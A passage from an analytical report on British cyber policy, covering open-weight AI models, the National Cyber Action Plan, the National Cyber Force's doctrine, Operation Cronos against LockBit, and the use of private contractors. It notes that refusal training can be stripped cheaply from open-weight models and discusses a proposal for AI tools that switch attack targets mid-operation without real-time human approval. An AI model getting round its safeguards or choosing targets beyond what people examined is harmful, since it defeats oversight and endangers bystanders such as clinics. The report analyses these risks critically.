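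For now, AI probably favours whoever can act on the flaws it finds. A browser maker can fix a flaw once and send the update to millions of people, but a hospital with old equipment may have no update to install and no spare machine to use while it tries to fix the problem. Attackers will do best against organisations like that, even if the most widely used software becomes safer.

### Models that nobody can recall

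OpenAI can keep its safeguards on for the public because it holds its models' weights. George Balston's RUSI commentary, published in September 2026, is about open-weight models, whose developers have given up that control. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC expects these models to match the cyber abilities of the latest closed models during 2027, since AISI's reporting suggests they trail by four to six months.

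Balston distinguishes two kinds of safeguard. Developers train a model to refuse some requests. These refusals are built into the weights, but people can remove them from an open-weight model quickly and cheaply. Separate programs can screen the model's inputs and outputs, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

The hardware to run a leading open-weight model costs well over £200,000. On Balston's figures, buying it becomes cheaper than renting after seven or eight months, excluding electricity and staff costs. The price would stop most lone hackers, but it is a modest business expense for a ransomware gang that makes tens of millions.

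For anyone else, using a hosting company is cheaper. None of the five companies in Balston's review documented compulsory screening. Where they offered screening, customers could generally configure it, call it separately or add it themselves. A company may do more than it publishes, so the review can't establish how easy these services are to abuse, but it suggests that a determined criminal could look for a company with weaker screening.

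Most documented criminal use has involved closed models, as Balston acknowledges. The record is probably skewed towards them, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their customers and publish reports about the ones they ban. Nobody can do this for a model that a gang runs on its own computers.

Balston wants Britain to clarify how its investigatory powers, the legal powers that police and intelligence agencies use to obtain data and intercept communications, apply to open-weight models before criminals use them routinely. He also wants the authorities to have the necessary relationships, guidance and capabilities ready. He does not call for a ban on the models. His approach makes sense for hosting companies, which may hold payment details or usage records that investigators could request. It will achieve less against a gang that runs its own hardware abroad, because there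 may be no company to ask.

Balston's concerns about open-source models are in tension with Tuncdogan's plan. The sovereign tools Tuncdogan wants for secret work would build on open-source software, and local open-source models are one of his options for running them. The qualities that worry Balston also make such models useful to a defence ministry, since no foreign company can withdraw them or see what the ministry is working on. Balston recognises this advantage, and his proposal is compatible with Tuncdogan's, but an international effort to stop developers from publishing powerful weights would not be.

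Open models also have a drawback as a route to independence. The one Balston prices, Kimi K3, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Running it on British hardware would keep the radar code in Britain, but somebody could still have trained the model to overlook certain flaws. Britain would have to test for that or choose a weaker model from a friendlier country.

### Making organisations fix what AI finds

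Better scanning for flaws does not oblige organisations to install patches. MacColl and Jarnecki addressed this wider problem in a February 2026 paper on what the government should put in its National Cyber Action Plan. They argue that successive governments relied on voluntary guidance and avoided imposing costs on business, which did little to reduce harm. An earlier RUSI commentary, *A Crossroads for UK Cyber Strategy*, identifies two causes: too few organisations have a commercial or legal reason to meet minimum standards, and technology companies have little incentive to invest in security.

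Their best example is the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025. It reportedly cost the carmaker £1.9 billion. The government also had to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan, and the Bank of England judged that the attack had contributed to slower national growth. A company deciding how much to spend on security has no reason to count losses that fall on others, which is a standard economic argument for regulation.

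The paper sets six priorities. The government should treat cyber security as a matter of economic security, and divide its effort better between hostile states and criminals, with help from a joint assessments unit. It should also improve public sector security and let people see whether it is carrying out its strategy. Company boards should have to take responsibility for cyber risk and report it openly. Regulators should have enough money to enforce existing rules, partly from annual fees on the organisations they regulate. Technology suppliers should be accountable for insecure products. Whittaker reports in *RUSI paper calls for a more interventionist UK cyber strategy* that the researchers wanted a consultation on software liability in 2026 and limited liability in government technology contracts from 2027.

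The case for enforcement is strong. Whittaker notes that regulators carried out 232 investigations under the main rules for critical infrastructure between 2021 and 2024 and imposed no formal sanctions. Some of those investigations may have persuaded companies to fix their problems, but a company that expects no penalty can reasonably delay fixing them.

Liability is harder to design, though AI strengthens the argument for it. A maker has less excuse for missing a flaw if a model could have found it cheaply before the product went on sale. But a badly written law could also hold liable the volunteers who maintain free software, who have no profits to pay damages with. The interviews behind the paper also cannot establish how many attacks a liability law would prevent or what it would cost.

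The government had already accepted much of the diagnosis. The Record's *UK government admits years of cyber policy have failed, announces reset* (2026) appeared a month before the paper, when ministers published a separate plan. Jarnecki welcomed that plan's transparency but asked who it was for. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that the National Cyber Action Plan was due by the end of 2025, came close to publication in July 2026 and then stalled when Keir Starmer resigned. Officials missed another date in mid-November and were aiming for 9 December. The plan was still unpublished on 5 December.

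The October budget, which came before the plan, provided some of the money. It set aside £70 million for a centre at the NCSC that will use AI to find flaws, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes Cyber Shield as a programme to build agents that detect, analyse and respond to threats. The programme is the closest the government has come to Tuncdogan's platform, but Chismon's warning about agents on live systems applies directly to it.

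The government has moved more slowly on regulation. It will consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, a year later than MacColl and Jarnecki wanted. It calls its Cyber Resilience Pledge a central pillar of the plan, but the pledge is voluntary. The two researchers warned in Computer Weekly's *UK government must get its hands dirty on security, report says* that the plan would be of limited use if compliance were voluntary. New legislation on critical infrastructure will have more force, but Martin reports that enforcement is not expected until 2028. By the NCSC's forecast, criminals will by then have been able for months to download models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

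## The National Cyber Force and how Britain should attack in cyberspace

While the NCSC protects British networks, the NCF disrupts the systems that terrorists, criminals and hostile states rely on, and tries to influence the people who use them. The NCF helps with defence only indirectly, for example by interfering with hacking groups that the NCSC is trying to keep out.

### A British compromise

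The government created the NCF in 2020, but British offensive cyber operations began much earlier. In RUSI's *On the Offensive*, Conrad Prince described the force as the next step in work that ministers had acknowledged since 2013. GCHQ's director said in 2018 that the agency had been developing and using offensive cyber techniques for well over a decade, and mentioned Afghanistan and Islamic State.

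The force puts staff from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) under one commander. According to the National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), defence and the intelligence agencies will each supply about half of the force's staff once it reaches full size. GCHQ contributes intelligence from around the world, MI6 its skill in running agents, and the military its experience of planning operations. The foreign and defence secretaries are jointly responsible for the force.

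In the book edited by MacColl and colleagues, Neil Ashdown, who co-leads the UK Offensive Cyber Working Group, calls the NCF the ultimate bureaucratic "fudge". It doesn't even have its own email domain. But he thinks compromise suits a small country, where officials who trust one another can set up a hybrid organisation without a long public fight. A new military command, the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force, has since complicated the arrangement because it now sets the NCF's priorities for defence work. Carolyn Swinney, an RAF officer, notes in the same book that this command has no authority over the NCF's structure or culture.

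US Cyber Command, by contrast, is a military organisation that defends networks as well as attacking them, and it can draw on far more people. Swinney cites an American audit that counted about 61,000 military cyber operators, of whom 14,542 worked under Cyber Command. American doctrine also strictly separates hacking from information operations, whereas the NCF readily combines them.

The most influential American theory holds that states are in constant contact through computer networks, so they must keep acting to hold the initiative. Ashdown objects that the theory reflects the concerns of the US military, and that constant campaigning is daunting for a middle-sized country. He would rather study what Britain has done with limited means. In the First World War, for example, it pushed its enemies onto less secure communication channels.

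### The doctrine and the three principles

The NCF's central idea is the doctrine of cognitive effect, which holds that an operation should change how adversaries think and behave, as well as damage their systems. If the NCF destroys a criminal gang's server, the gang may rent another by the next day. But if the NCF occasionally corrupts the gang's files and blocks some of its messages, the gang may spend weeks looking for the fault, and its members may begin to suspect their equipment or one another.

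The National Cyber Force says it has learned from experience that impairing a system over time often works better than shutting it down, though it keeps destruction as an option. It rarely admits to operations, partly because an adversary who doesn't know why a system is failing will find it harder to fix.

Three principles govern the operations. They must be accountable, meaning lawful, ethical, and subject to ministerial approval, judicial oversight and parliamentary scrutiny. They must be precise, which requires planners to understand the target well enough to hit the right thing at the right time. They must also be calibrated, meaning planners weigh the likely effects, including the risk that the adversary will escalate.

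Ten days after the NCF published its statement, six experts responded in RUSI's *Evaluating the National Cyber Force's 'Responsible Cyber Power in Practice'*. The historian Rory Cormac found the doctrine familiar because Clement Attlee, prime minister at the start of the Cold War, had talked of covert "pinprick" operations against carefully selected targets. Erica Lonergan was more critical, arguing that the doctrine relies on untested assumptions about how ambiguous operations lead adversaries to behave as Britain wants. For example, a gang that loses faith in its servers might buy better ones instead of giving up.

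Lonergan also saw a conflict between secrecy and sending a message, which matters for deterrence because a threat works only if the adversary knows who is making it. A state can deter an attack by threatening punishment, or by making the attack less likely to succeed, which strategists call denial. Tim Stevens wrote that threats of punishment by cyber attack rarely work, and that the NCF was right to focus elsewhere. He thought its operations still amounted to denial, because they reduce an adversary's freedom to act. That is consistent with the NCF's secrecy, since a broken server hampers its owner even if the owner doesn't know who broke it.

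Riam Kim-Mcleod is more hopeful about deterring criminals. In RUSI's *Licence to Operate*, she notes that a Russian-language crime forum banned discussion of ransomware in 2021, after an attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline made the forum's users fear the police. But ransomware attacks continued, and by early 2024 one group, LockBit, had attacked more than 2,500 victims and extorted over $500 million.

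### Operation Cronos

The main case study in MacColl and colleagues' book comes from law enforcement, because there is so little public evidence about the NCF's own operations. Monica Kello and Richard Harknett examine Operation Cronos, the campaign against LockBit that Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led with foreign partners. LockBit was then the world's most prolific ransomware service. It supplied software to affiliates and took a share of the ransoms they collected.

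Kello and Harknett use Cronos to illustrate what they call friction, meaning deliberate interference that makes it harder for an adversary to function. This interference can be technical, organisational or psychological.

The NCA began the technical work by hiding inside LockBit's systems for a long period. In February 2024 it took over the platform that affiliates used to build and run attacks and the website where the gang published stolen data. The NCA and its partners also took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and gained access to over 1,500 decryption tools. They collected the platform's source code and records of the gang's negotiations with victims.

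As a result, LockBit's leaders could no longer contact their affiliates securely to give instructions or move them to new servers. But a gang can rebuild its technology, so the NCA set out to stop LockBit from recovering by breaking the trust between its owners, programmers, affiliates and victims.

The NCA and its partners revealed the usernames of all 194 affiliates, and showed that LockBit had kept data it had promised to delete when victims paid. They also used the gang's own website to count down to the naming of its leader. He had been so sure of his anonymity that he had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. In May 2024 they named him as Dmitry Khoroshev, and Britain, the United States and Australia imposed sanctions on him. Many criminals already thought him arrogant, and they ridiculed him and kept their distance.

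LockBit put up a new site within a week of the February takeover, but filled it with victims from earlier attacks. Kello and Harknett conclude that the group never recovered effectively. They also link Cronos to the breakup of the large groups, fewer victims paying, and smaller payments from those who do.

There is strong evidence that Cronos badly damaged LockBit, but its effect on the rest of the ransomware trade is much less certain. Victims may be paying less for other reasons, such as better backups. The chapter also relies on interviews with three senior NCA officials, who have an interest in the operation's reputation. One of them is Will Lyne, MacColl's co-author on AI and ransomware.

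Cronos is also an imperfect test of the NCF's doctrine. Much of the psychological damage came from publicity, which the NCF usually avoids. The force does sometimes expose information covertly, but an anonymous leak would not have shown other criminals that the police had been inside LockBit's systems. LockBit's affiliates could also move to another gang when they lost confidence in their leader, but Russian intelligence officers can't change employers so easily.

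Kello and Harknett believe that the NCA and the NCF independently came to see the value of cognitive effects. This is hard to accept without more evidence, because another of their interviewees, the NCA director general James Babbage, was the NCF's first commander and launched its 2023 statement. His move gives the two organisations an obvious connection, though it doesn't prove that the doctrine influenced Cronos.

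The doctrine may be less useful in war. Andrew Dwyer, an academic who contributed to the book's conclusion, urges the NCF to examine the limits of cognitive effects in conflicts, where disabling military equipment becomes more important. Making an air defence crew doubt its radar could be very valuable, but disabling the radar would probably be safer for a pilot about to fly past.

### Whether restraint would cost Britain a war

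Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos worry that Britain's principles would put it at a disadvantage in wartime. In their chapter, they describe six kinds of cyber campaign, each with a different target:

1. weapons and military command systems
2. the transport, telecoms and energy that armed forces depend on
3. arms factories and repair depots
4. the civilian economy
5. courts, tax offices and other civil administration
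6. water, food supplies and hospitals.

Soesanto and Gajos give each campaign 50 points of effort to spread over the stages of a war, because they assume that skilled operators and access to enemy networks are scarce. The two campaigns that most directly hinder enemy forces peak as the cyber war begins. The others dominate later, when the aim is to exhaust the enemy and stop it from rebuilding. Soesanto and Gajos also assess each campaign against the law of armed conflict, and find that strikes on military systems would mostly comply, while attacks on water and hospitals would violate all the law's principles. They conclude that adversaries will not hold back, so Britain's commitment to acting responsibly could become a strategic weakness.

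The points reflect Soesanto and Gajos's judgement about priorities, so the model isn't evidence that attacking civilians would help to win a war, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would. They themselves write that no cyber operation has ever stopped a tank or directly killed anyone. Swinney notes that cyber attacks have been a constant feature of the war in Ukraine but less decisive than many analysts expected. Prince warned in 2020 that complex attacks can take months or years to prepare and may last only a few hours before back-up systems take over.

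Even if Britain abandoned the NCF's three principles, the law of armed conflict would still forbid the most extreme campaigns. Soesanto and Gajos have a stronger case on targets whose legal status is disputed, such as a railway that carries both commuters and ammunition. The NCF might be more cautious about these targets than the law requires, which could put Britain at a military disadvantage.

Charl van der Walt and three colleagues at the security company Orange Cyberdefense take nearly the opposite view in the same book. They argue that the principles cause delay when officials treat them as a compliance check on every technical action. If ministers agree in advance on the aim, the limits and the standard of evidence, operators can act quickly without returning for permission. The principles could then make the NCF more effective.

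They add that Russia and China also face constraints. Russian cyber units answer to the political leadership, and their agencies compete for the Kremlin's favour and money. The Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the armed forces. Both countries treat public opinion as a main target, while British operators may prefer attacks on computers because the results are easier to measure and justify.

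This usefully corrects the idea that Britain's adversaries can do whatever they like. However, political control limits only who may give an order, so a Russian officer can still attack a hospital if the Kremlin approves. Humanitarian law also restricts the orders themselves, whoever gives them. The argument about speed is more convincing, though van der Walt and his colleagues give no example of a British operation that advance approval made faster. Advance approval would also work only for situations that ministers had foreseen.

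### Letting AI choose another target

DW, the serving NCF official, takes the idea of advance limits further and imagines three versions of 2035. In the first, technology companies set the rules and people connect their brains directly to computers. In the second, China leads the world in AI and exports surveillance systems that inform the decisions of whole governments. In the third, companies keep advancing AI, but its misuse has made the public sceptical.

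In all three, leaders rely more heavily on computers and make decisions faster. DW concludes that the NCF should replace "precise" with "proportionate" in its list of principles.

When an operation misses its target, planners have to find and study a new one, prepare another attack and pay for all of it again. Conventional forces call this the precision paradox, because pursuing accuracy can lead to more strikes and higher costs. DW suggests the problem may be worse in cyberspace, where a defender can cut off access within hours. The proposed answer is for people to set the limits of what is proportionate, and for autonomous tools to switch within those limits from the planned target to others that appear.

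Suppose the NCF plans to disable a server that a hostile state uses to spread disinformation, but an hour before the attack the server's owner fixes the flaw it relies on. At present the planners might have to start again. Under DW's proposal, an AI tool could find a second server in the same network and disable that one, if the expected harm stayed within the agreed limit.

Software that chooses a second server to attack during an operation might choose one that also holds a clinic's appointment records. Planners may have studied the first server for weeks, but the software found the second only minutes ago. The National Cyber Force says it relies on reconnaissance, several stages of approval and capabilities that behave predictably, all of which are harder to maintain when software chooses the target mid-operation.

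Proportionality also can't fully replace precision. A precise operation hits what its planners meant to hit, and a proportionate one does no more harm than its purpose justifies, so an operation can be either one without being the other. DW says that the change would not permit indiscriminate attacks and that operators would remain accountable to the law. But a minister who approved a category of targets might know nothing about the server that the tool eventually selected.

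AISI's Zero Energy results show that AI has made the proposal more practical since DW wrote it, but those tests did not measure whether a model would stay within a limit on harm to bystanders. Chismon thinks a clear signal of success favours attackers, but it mainly helps those who don't care about side effects. An NCF tool would also have to estimate the harm to a clinic, and might get no signal that its estimate was wrong.

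A more cautious version would let a tool switch only between targets that people had already examined. It would miss some fleeting opportunities but avoid much of the delay DW warns about. Even this version could go beyond current policy. DW notes that the Ministry of Defence accepts that human control need not always mean real-time supervision, but says so in the context of defence.

DW also proposes reconsidering where lawful influence ends and illegal coercion begins. Future technology might let Britain distort almost everything a foreign leader sees, so that the leader takes a decision they would never otherwise have considered. Some lawyers would call this coercion, and DW suggests that Britain may need to adapt its position to exploit such opportunities. But Russia or China could use the same argument to justify manipulating British ministers. Britain already takes a more permissive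 view than many countries of how sovereignty applies in cyberspace, as Pia Hüsch pointed out in the 2023 evaluation for RUSI.

Any of these changes would need public support. Kim-Mcleod argues that the NCF should treat openness as a strategic requirement, and that a public that understands offensive operations may tolerate more risk. That is plausible but untested, and even an informed public might not tolerate a serious error, such as an autonomous tool wiping a clinic's records.

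### Hiring private companies

The NCF could also expand by using more people, but many with the right skills work for private companies. Hüsch and Charles Coventry, a barrister and army legal officer, examine how the state might employ them. Some options, such as secondments, already exist for defensive work. Others are much looser, such as a letter of marque, which governments once gave to private ships. It would let a company attack a broad class of enemies and perhaps keep some of the proceeds.

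Hüsch and Coventry think a tightly limited warrant suits Britain best. A secretary of state would authorise a company to do things that would otherwise break British law, such as damaging a computer without its owner's permission. A contract would then specify the targets, the tools and perhaps the individual employees. Such agreements typically need renewing within six months. The warrant would protect the company from criminal and civil liability in Britain, and the government would keep control of the task.

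A warrant would not protect employees from the laws of other countries. Someone who had disabled a foreign server for the NCF could be arrested on holiday, either in that country or in one willing to extradite them. A warrant also could not excuse a war crime. The more closely the government directed a company, the more likely Britain would be to bear responsibility under international law for what the company did. Looser instructions might reduce that responsibility, but would also make a damaging mistake more likely.

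Small companies may need to build an offensive tool to show the government what they can do, but building it without a warrant could be illegal under the Computer Misuse Act.

Hüsch and Coventry found no public example of a British contract for truly offensive operations, so their model is hypothetical. They think letters of marque and "deputisation", two ideas prominent in the American debate, have limited relevance to Britain. Opinion within RUSI may be more varied, as their colleague Gareth Mott wrote a paper in February 2026 on deputising UK operations against cybercrime.

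Prince considers private companies fundamental to expanding Britain's capabilities. He doubts the NCF can be the government's only organisation for offensive operations, and would make it a centre of expertise that supports others. Under that model, the police could still lead operations like Cronos, with the NCF providing skills or access they lacked.
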